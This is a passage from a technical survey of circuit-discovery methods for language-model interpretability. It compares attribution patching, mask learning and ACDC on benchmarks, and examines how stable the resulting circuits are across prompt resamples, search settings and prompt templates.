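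A straight path between the two inputs may still pass through regions where the gradient is uninformative. EAP-GP therefore uses the model's gradients to choose its path step by step, which takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. The results are mixed. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-GP and EAP-IG on the indirect-object task using the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. EAP-GP scored −0.97 and EAP-IG 0.87 on an ordinary model, and they scored −0.70 and 0.60 respectively on an adversarially trained one.

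Relevance patching needs only a single backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains that it replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes. This raised the time per prompt on Pythia-2.8B from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds. In two circuit-discovery tests, applying the correction only to selected components took at most 20% longer than EAP alone.

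*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly, learns how far attribution patching's estimates are off, and applies the correction to other components or prompts. It also notes that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because even a perfect estimate gives only the effect of changing one edge while everything else stays intact, whereas testing a circuit means ablating thousands of edges together.

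### Learning which edges to keep

Mask learning addresses this by ablating many edges together during the search. Each edge gets a number α between 0 and 1, and the downstream component receives

α × clean value + (1 − α) × corrupted value

Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers to make

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ × (size of the mask)

as small as possible. A higher λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the analyst keeps the edges with the highest values. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a method of this kind. In GPT-2, its circuits needed less than half as many edges as those from ACDC or EAP to reach the same faithfulness. Its authors also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model than most circuit searches have covered.

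For each edge, uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a probability θ that the edge belongs to the circuit. On each training step, UGS partly ablates the edge with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise either keeps it intact or ablates it completely. Most of the partial ablations therefore go to edges whose membership is still uncertain. An edge with θ = 0.5 is partly ablated a quarter of the time, but one with θ = 0.99 only about 1% of the time.

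Masks avoid ACDC's dependence on the order of removal, but the analyst has to set λ, the learning rate and the starting values. Masks can also need too much memory. Mueller and colleagues could not run UGS on their larger models with an 80 GB GPU, even with one prompt at a time.

Most of these methods need matched clean and corrupted prompts, but IBCircuit, another mask method, needs only clean ones. It trains the mask to preserve task performance while limiting how much information passes through it. Barez and colleagues describe a method that learns masks for nodes rather than single edges, at several scales from entire blocks down to individual neurons.

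### Turning scores into a circuit

Attribution methods and some mask methods only rank edges, so the analyst still has to decide which ones form the circuit. The simplest rule is to keep the n edges with the highest scores, but some of these may not lie on a complete path from input to output. For example, an edge from an attention head to the output is of little use if the circuit omits every edge into that head.

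A greedy search avoids that problem. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, this kind of search raised EAP-IG's area under the curve by 0.81 on the indirect-object task, and EAP-GP's by 0.48.

Whether the sign of an edge's score matters depends on the metric. Mueller and colleagues keep the edges that most help the model give the right answer when they measure the circuit performance ratio, and the edges with the largest effects in either direction when they measure the circuit-model distance.

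### What the benchmarks found

The MIB benchmark covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it does well. The researchers also trained a separate small transformer to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, so that they could check the edges directly.

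The table gives some of the results from using corrupted values as replacements. The first four columns show the circuit-model distance (0 is best). The last column shows how well the scores separate the planted circuit's edges from the rest (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama 8B | Easy science questions, Llama 8B | Planted circuit |
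|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

The missing results are from runs that would have taken more than a week or needed too much memory. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average, but that plain EAP, EAP-IG-activations and UGS are still competitive. The difference between EAP-IG-inputs and EAP is clearer in the performance ratio. On the indirect-object task, EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.63 for Qwen and 3.20 for Gemma, while EAP scored 0.26 and 1.29.

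Exact patching did worse than its approximations in two of the three columns where it was tested. This may be partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it. It also scores each edge separately, as EAP does, but UGS, which considers many edges together, did not perform best either.

Two other patterns follow partly from the benchmark's design. EAP scored worse with mean replacements than with corrupted ones (0.29 against 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small), as expected, since the final test uses corrupted values. Searches over nodes also did badly, because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

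*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to set the starting values for Edge Pruning, so that the slower method has less to learn. Their hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

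On the indirect-object task, the hybrid had a performance ratio of 2.43 for GPT-2 small and 1.88 for Qwen, compared with 1.89 and 1.73 for EAP-IG-inputs on the same private test. Arad and colleagues list 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG-inputs, which makes the gain for Qwen look larger, but those figures match the public-test results in Mueller and colleagues' paper. Exact patching scored 2.39 for GPT-2 small, about the same as the hybrid. The team tested its ensembles only on these two small models, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to larger ones.

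Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They dropped edges whose effect changed sign between resamples of the data, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive effects, and replaced the greedy search with an optimisation problem. These changes raised the performance ratio for indirect objects in Llama 8B from 2.04, the EAP-IG-inputs result, to 2.39 on the same private test. The method did worse than EAP and EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where its circuit-model distance was 0.45, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the other two.

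Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output. Their method did well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02. In Qwen, however, the distance was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for random scores.

### Models with planted circuits

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers, each trained so that a known circuit does its task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new method, CircuitLasso, on 17 InterpBench tasks. It measured the number of errors per circuit, counting both missing and wrongly included edges.

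| Method | Mean errors | Mean seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso, linear version | 3.16 | 16.3 |

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso averaged 2.84 errors, slightly fewer than the linear version, but took 3.7 times as long. For each of the three methods in the table, 72% to 81% of the errors were missing edges.

Planted circuits make scoring unambiguous, but the models that contain them are unlike the ones researchers want to explain. The MIB model has six layers with four heads each, and its training pushed the computation into the chosen edges. A search method that works on this model may do worse on one where training has spread a task over many redundant components.

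### Why ACDC can win by a wide margin

Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict the benchmark. They used sequences of random words in which five words reappear and the model has to give the word that followed them the first time. They found circuits with ACDC, then used EAP-IG to find circuits with the same number of edges. In the four Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B parameters, the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15%.

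Circuit size explains much of the difference. The ACDC circuits in these models had on average between 2.8% and 12.3% of all edges. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy. MIB's scores give little weight to failures at small sizes because they average over circuits ranging from almost no edges to the whole model. If a method recovered none of the behaviour with up to 5% of the edges and all of it from 10% upwards, its circuit-model distance, computed at the benchmark's ten sizes, would still be only about 0.07.

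The comparison also used circuit sizes that suited ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues had chosen ACDC's thresholds partly by requiring that the circuit retain at least 80% of the accuracy in a trial run, and they did not choose a size at which EAP-IG did well.

Disconnected edges probably add to the gap. They selected the top-scoring EAP-IG edges without requiring them to form complete paths, and give this as a reason for preferring ACDC. Greedy selection improved results in other work, which suggests that a different selection rule could have helped EAP-IG. But Mueller and colleagues also took the top-scoring edges for EAP-IG and got good results, so disconnected edges are unlikely to be the full explanation.

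The two studies also use different criteria for the output. MIB compares only the logits of two answers, whereas the Pythia test requires the right word to rank first in the entire vocabulary. ACDC had an advantage in the Pythia test because its KL divergence covers the whole output distribution.

Circuit size also depends on the task. *MechRL* (2026) compared search methods on ten behaviours and found that EAP-IG with greedy selection gave faithful circuits of around a hundred edges when the behaviour was sharply localised, as in the greater-than task. Sizes varied widely on other behaviours. ACDC generally gave small circuits but required a lot of computation.

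A fixed size can also put ACDC at a disadvantage. Seth and colleagues compared six methods from CircuitKIT on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using a fixed number of nodes. The table shows how much of the behaviour each circuit recovered when they patched the rest of the model with corrupted values, and when they set the rest to zero. It also shows how many of 15 known heads were among each method's top 15 components. The times in the table include both evaluations.

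| Method | Recovered, corrupted values | Recovered, zero | Known heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

ACDC returns a set of edges whose size depends on the threshold, and Seth and colleagues attribute its poor scores to forcing that set into a fixed number of nodes. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about ACDC's circuits in their original form. CD-T uses no gradients. It splits every activation into a part that is relevant to the chosen source and a part that is not, then carries both parts forward through the model. Its result is also hard to interpret, because twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, which the list of known heads leaves out. CD-T could find a good circuit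 and still score zero on that list.

The benchmark ranking alone is not a good reason to choose EAP-IG for a very small circuit. The analyst needs to check faithfulness at the intended size, and may do better by using attribution to discard most edges and then ACDC to prune the rest.

### Separating token positions

These searches usually include an edge at every token position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that this can distort the ranking in two ways. An edge that scores 5 at one position and −5 at another totals zero, although it matters at both. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions outranks an edge that scores 8 at a single position.

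They measured both problems with EAP on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while changing the sample of prompts replaced only 3.9%. Ranking edges by their total over positions instead of their highest score at any one position replaced 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for changing the prompts.

PEAP gives each component a separate node at each position and adds edges for the information that attention heads carry between positions. To estimate the importance of such an edge, PEAP takes a single query, key or value from the corrupted prompt and recomputes the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the score. This requires extra attention calculations but no separate run of the whole model for each edge.

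On the greater-than task, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a position-blind circuit has to include each of its edges at every position.

Positions are easy to match when all prompts have the same length. When lengths vary, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the edge scores within each span. Across two models and three tasks, this method gave a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than ignoring positions. Spans defined and labelled by a language model worked about as well as those made by people.

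### Run times in 2026

The fastest recent methods take minutes on models where exact patching takes hours. *S^3martCirc* (2026) compares a self-supervised method of the same name with older ones. The table shows how long the methods take to find circuits for acronym completion in GPT-2 and for the indirect-object task in a Llama model.

| Method | GPT-2, acronyms | Llama, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
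| Exact activation patching | 1 h 44 min | 17 h 57 min |
| Attribution patching | 5 min | 19 min |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | 58 min | 3 h 26 min |
| Learned pruning | 57 min | 3 h 14 min |
| IBCircuit | 7 min | 27 min |
| S^3martCirc | 3 min | 15 min |

For Llama, exact patching took 57 times as long as attribution patching, far less than the number of passes per edge would suggest. Run time also depends on how many components a method scores and how many prompts it processes together. Integrated gradients took about 11 times as long as plain attribution here, but in CircuitKIT's test on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG took only about a third longer than EAP. Times from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

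Among newer methods, ACC++ traces a circuit for a single prompt in one forward pass, but it follows only the paths that run through attention. *MechRL* uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the edges, so that a new behaviour needs no fresh search. The policy was tested on ten behaviours, seven of which were absent from its training. It found circuits for those seven, but ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours, and EAP-IG needed far less compute.

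## Repeating the search on new data and settings

A circuit search returns one circuit from one set of prompts, but another set from the same generator might produce a different one. Running the search on many such sets and comparing the circuits tests this directly.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimate with three steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, by patching it or by estimating what patching it would do.
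2. Average each edge's scores over the sample, as an estimate of its true average effect.
3. Apply a selection rule, such as keeping the 20 edges with the highest averages.

The third step can turn a small change in the averages into a different circuit. Suppose the edge in 20th place has an average of 0.051 and the next edge has 0.049. If a new sample swaps these two values, each average changes by only about 4%, but the second edge replaces the first in the circuit. When dozens of edges have averages near the cutoff, many can enter or leave the circuit at once.

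How far the averages move depends on how much an edge's score varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. They patched every edge on each prompt in GPT-2 small, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The coefficient was often about 0.5. For EAP's estimates of the same effects it was often above 1, so the gradient approximation adds noise to the existing variation.

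A coefficient of variation above 1 would make a score from a single prompt nearly useless, but the search averages scores over many prompts. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If the coefficient is 1, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of its value, and one over 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 1%. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports a consistent result for image models, where circuits became steadily more stable as the number of samples grew, although edges leaving attention heads were the least stable. But more prompts do not remove systematic errors. If EAP scores a saturated edge at zero on every prompt, the search will leave that edge out every time.

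### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 distinct edges in total, so J = 15/25 = 0.6. If they share 17 edges, J is 17/23, or about 0.74. They must share at least 18 for J to exceed 0.8, since 18/22 is about 0.82.

The index is coarse for very small circuits. Two equal-sized circuits with fewer than ten edges can exceed 0.8 only if they are identical. The index also penalises differences in size, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 40-edge circuit scores only 0.25.

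Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one also has, is more informative for circuits of unequal size. *Circuit Condensation* trained models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, then used containment to compare the resulting circuits with larger ones from the original models. The larger circuits contained a median of 100% of the smaller circuits' edges, while random edge sets of the same size as the larger circuits contained 8%.

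The random comparison matters because chance overlap grows with circuit size. Two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge, but if each contained 20% of the model's edges, their overlap score would be about 0.11.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran repeated searches in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They used the indirect-object, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks, with EAP-IG as the main search method, and changed the prompts in three ways:

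- **Bootstrap:** they drew prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets and ran the whole search on each.
- **New datasets:** they generated fresh prompts of the same kind.
- **Paraphrases:** they reworded the prompts, except in the agreement task, where they considered the prompts too simple to reword.

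The table shows the mean Jaccard index over pairs of circuits for the combinations that they tabulate.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
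| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| **Mean** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The perfect scores for agreement in GPT-2 small are less impressive than they look, because the circuit has only one edge. Without that row, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50. The last column covers fewer combinations than the others. On the five with all three results, the means are 0.43 for bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

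Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning. The comparison only weakly supports this. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. Circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's, also varied between the two. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, it was 66% with bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. The two sets of runs probably differed in something else as well, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

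Circuit error was fairly steady across bootstrap resamples, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.123, so searches on resampled data found circuits with different edges but similar quality. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. This could mean that the searches found a few distinct circuits, or only that a few edges near the cutoff were included in some circuits and not others.

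### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the search on each task. The versions differed in how they scored the edges, whether they added the scores over prompts or took the median, and which replacement values they used. For each task, Méloux and colleagues compared all seven circuits with the most central one, which they call the median circuit.

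In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.086 on the greater-than task and 0.071 on the indirect-object task. Méloux and colleagues describe the greater-than pair as almost disjoint. The circuit sizes imply that this pair, with 10 and 28 edges, shared three edges, and that the indirect-object pair, with nine and six, shared one.

The greater-than comparison changed two settings at once. One circuit came from summed scores and mean replacements, and the other from median scores and corrupted replacements. When only the replacement values changed, the search returned 16 edges, all of which were in the 28-edge circuit. The index for that pair was only 0.571 because the circuits differed in size. One circuit can contain all of another even when the index is much lower. For indirect objects in the base Llama model, one version returned 448 edges and had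 an index of 0.016 against a median circuit of seven edges, which implies that all seven were among the 448.

A larger test on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small varied several settings together and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Half of those edges were in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 were in at least 30%, and only a handful were in more than 80%. The circuits therefore all came from a small part of the model but had few edges in common.

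In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between them varied most at a strength of about 0.2. As they acknowledge, changing the strength changes the question the search answers, so the result is a reason to report the strength but not evidence that the search is unreliable.

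### A minimum standard for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit study report the mean Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error, computed over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8. In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. Other methods, such as the one in *Certified Circuits* (2026), are designed to guarantee stability in advance.

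Many of the unstable circuits were too inaccurate to use as explanations. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the seven versions of the search returned circuits of 3 to 33 edges, with a circuit error of at least 69% on the indirect-object task and at least 73% on the agreement task. When a circuit captures almost none of the behaviour, the search may be choosing among edges that hardly matter, so its instability is weak evidence that good circuits are unstable too.

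The result for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is more informative, because the task is the most familiar in the field and the circuit is reasonably good. With the default settings, the circuit had 20 edges and a circuit error of 11%. Its bootstrap overlap was still below 0.8, at 0.67, which means that two such circuits typically share about 16 of their 20 edges.

The index also counts every edge equally, so losing the most important edge lowers it no more than losing the least important. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. *CircuitSteer* (2026) shows that circuits with different edges can have similar effects on a model. The method finds circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and combines the features' directions into steering vectors, which change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. Across two random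 samples of examples, the circuits had an edge overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and they had similar effects on behaviour. The method averages over many features, so a few changed edges make little difference. The instability is therefore tolerable for steering the model but not for naming the exact edges.

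### A more stable edge score

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when new prompts are drawn from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much a single circuit's score varies from prompt to prompt.

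They reduce resampling variance by changing how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the gradient averaged over K steps. This gives every step's gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps and jumps during others. Conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step:

EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) · (average of gₖ)

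CEAP = Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the activation at step k and gₖ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to it.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the two methods rank a pair of edges differently. In three steps, the activations and gradients are:

| Step | Edge 1, change | Edge 1, gradient | Edge 2, change | Edge 2, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
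| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Patching edge 1 changes the output by 2/3, and patching edge 2 changes it by 1, so edge 2 matters more. CEAP gives these same values. EAP-IG gives edge 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 and edge 2 a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it wrongly ranks edge 1 higher. Most of edge 1's change happens in the second step, where it has no effect on the output, but EAP-IG weights all three steps equally.

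Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. A transformer's output is not such a sum, because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the proof makes CEAP more plausible but doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

They tested both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000, searched each sample and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about as much. They plot the gains against circuit size and give no average, so there is no single figure to compare with the 0.561 from the bootstrap study.

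On the agreement task in GPT-2 XL, CEAP's circuits reached the same faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. One reason CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful may be that both methods score edges without the ablations that the final test applies to the rest of the model.

### Different templates, different circuits

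More prompts or a better score should reduce resampling variance, but rephrasing variance may remain because the model may process differently worded prompts in different ways. To test this, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from each task, covering many templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt.

Wu and colleagues found that circuits depended on the template in all three tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost no edges in common across groups. On the greater-than task, where the "templates" differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, most circuits formed a continuum rather than separate groups.

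The agreement templates also differ in more than wording. In "The keys from the cabinets", the verb has to agree with the first noun, so the model must carry information forward from an earlier position. In "The keys that the cabinet", the next verb has to agree with the noun just before it. A model could reasonably use different edges for these two tasks, which may account for some of the separation.

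This also helps reconcile the result with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrase. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the bootstrap study as evidence that rephrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but in the published version paraphrases gave the highest average overlap. That average excludes the agreement task. It also comes from circuits that each summarise a whole dataset, so differences between single prompts partly cancel out.

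Wu and colleagues give an example of a circuit that fails to transfer. They found one circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction, but the result may have a simpler explanation. Every edge outside the circuit carried values from the corrupted prompt, for which the other verb form is right, so a circuit that transmitted nothing would also give the wrong answer. The second prompt's circuit mostly transferred to the first prompt, where it favoured the right form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

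They also asked whether sparse models, in which most weights are zero, use one circuit for all templates. They tested models trained on Python code that had to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The average overlap between templates was about 0.37 in two ordinary models and between 0.21 and 0.34 in the sparse ones. An index of 0.37 means that two circuits of equal size share about 54% of their edges, so even circuits described as different have much in common. On a second coding task, overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.42 in the ordinary models and from 0.32 to 0.45 in the sparse ones. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between the two tasks, so the sparsest models may reuse the same few edges for everything.

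The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible because a task can appear in countless templates. The full paper says only that it may be challenging, which is all the experiments support. A few circuits could cover most templates if those templates fell into a few groups, as the agreement templates did. An analyst can still limit a claim to the templates used in the search, and test the circuit on others before extending the claim to them.

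*Beyond Patching* averages the gradients from five paraphrases of each prompt before it scores the components, so that effects specific to one wording partly cancel. This should help if the model uses the same mechanism for every paraphrase and the gradients differ only by noise. If the model uses separate circuits for two wordings, the average will mix them and may describe neither circuit.

### The spread between single prompts

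A circuit that is faithful on average can still be far from the full model on particular prompts. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2024 for the published indirect-object circuit. The share of the logit difference it recovered varied by up to 50 percentage points even within the middle half of the prompts. They warned that very high and very low scores could balance out in the average, and recommended reporting the worst case as well.

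Wu and colleagues reply that most of the extreme scores come from how researchers define the measure. They use unfaithfulness, which is the distance of the faithfulness score from 1:

U = |Q(circuit) − Q(model)| / |Q(model)|

where Q is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A small denominator can make a minor error look enormous:

| | Q(model) | Q(circuit) | Gap | U |
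|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 |

The circuit is five times closer to the model on the second prompt, but its unfaithfulness there is ten times higher.

To check that this happens in practice, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt from one agreement template in GPT-2 small. Although each circuit only had to fit one prompt, the scores still varied widely. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Across prompts, the highest scores usually came with a very small Q(model). The gap between the circuit's and the model's outputs tended to be larger when Q(model) was large, so the circuits with extreme scores were not the ones furthest from the model.

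The denominator explains only part of this. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, a few important edges contribute much more than usual while the rest change little, an effect Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. When the response is weak, importance is spread more evenly, so a circuit with the same number of edges captures a smaller share of it. The circuit therefore does account for a smaller share of the model's response on those prompts, even though the missing amount is small in absolute terms.

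The reply is convincing for scores in the thousands of percent, but less complete for the 50-point range that Miller and colleagues found in the middle half of their prompts, where the denominators need not be close to zero. Reporting the gap alongside the ratio would help separate the two cases. For the overall score, Wu and colleagues recommend using the ratio of the means rather than the mean of the ratios, so that prompts with a weak response have less weight.

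Because scores vary between prompts, the average score is also uncertain when the circuit stays fixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures this by drawing two bootstrap samples from the same 200 test prompts and scoring the same circuit on both. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the 95th percentile of the differences as a noise floor. For sequence-completion tasks, the floor was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points. A circuit that scores three points lower in faithfulness on a new set of prompts may therefore be no less faithful on that set than on the old one.

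## Judging whether two circuits are two mechanisms

Searches on two kinds of prompts may return different edges for three reasons. The search may be noisy, in which case another run on the same kind of prompts would have changed the edges just as much. Several sets of edges may each be enough for the same computation, and the search may return a different set each time. Or the model may process the two kinds of prompts differently. Edge overlap can be equally low in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

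An analyst can measure the noise in circuit extraction by drawing several datasets for each condition and searching for a circuit with each one. If circuits from the same condition overlap about as much as circuits from different conditions, the condition explains little of the variation among them.

A transfer test runs each circuit on the other condition's prompts. The fair comparison is with the circuit found for those prompts, because one condition may simply be harder:

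shortfall from i to j = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j)

where f is faithfulness or accuracy and Cᵢ is the circuit found on condition i. Suppose C₁ scores 0.95 on its own prompts and 0.80 on condition 2, where C₂ scores 0.81. The shortfall is only 0.01, so the drop from 0.95 reflects harder prompts and not a different mechanism. Large shortfalls in both directions are evidence of two mechanisms. The same test between repeated extractions from one condition shows whether the search is choosing among equally good circuits or missing edges that matter.

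An interchange test compares internal states instead of circuits. The analyst copies an activation from a run on one kind of prompt into a run on the other kind. If the model then gives the answer to the first prompt, its later layers use both kinds of state in the same way.

### Common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied all three tests to their copying task, in which a sequence of words reappears and the model should give the word that followed it the first time. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could vary them while keeping the task fixed.

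They sorted the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' training text and used four frequency bands. Within a band, the most common token is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

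| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. But most of the variation was unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. These circuits did about equally well on one another's test prompts, so the search mostly selected among equally good sets of edges.

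The researchers then grouped edges by how many of the five conditions' circuits contained them. Edges found in all five recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. They left Pythia-70M out of this estimate because it often fails the task even when intact. Edges found in only one condition gave zero accuracy on their own, and only 1% to 2% of them recurred in all three extractions.

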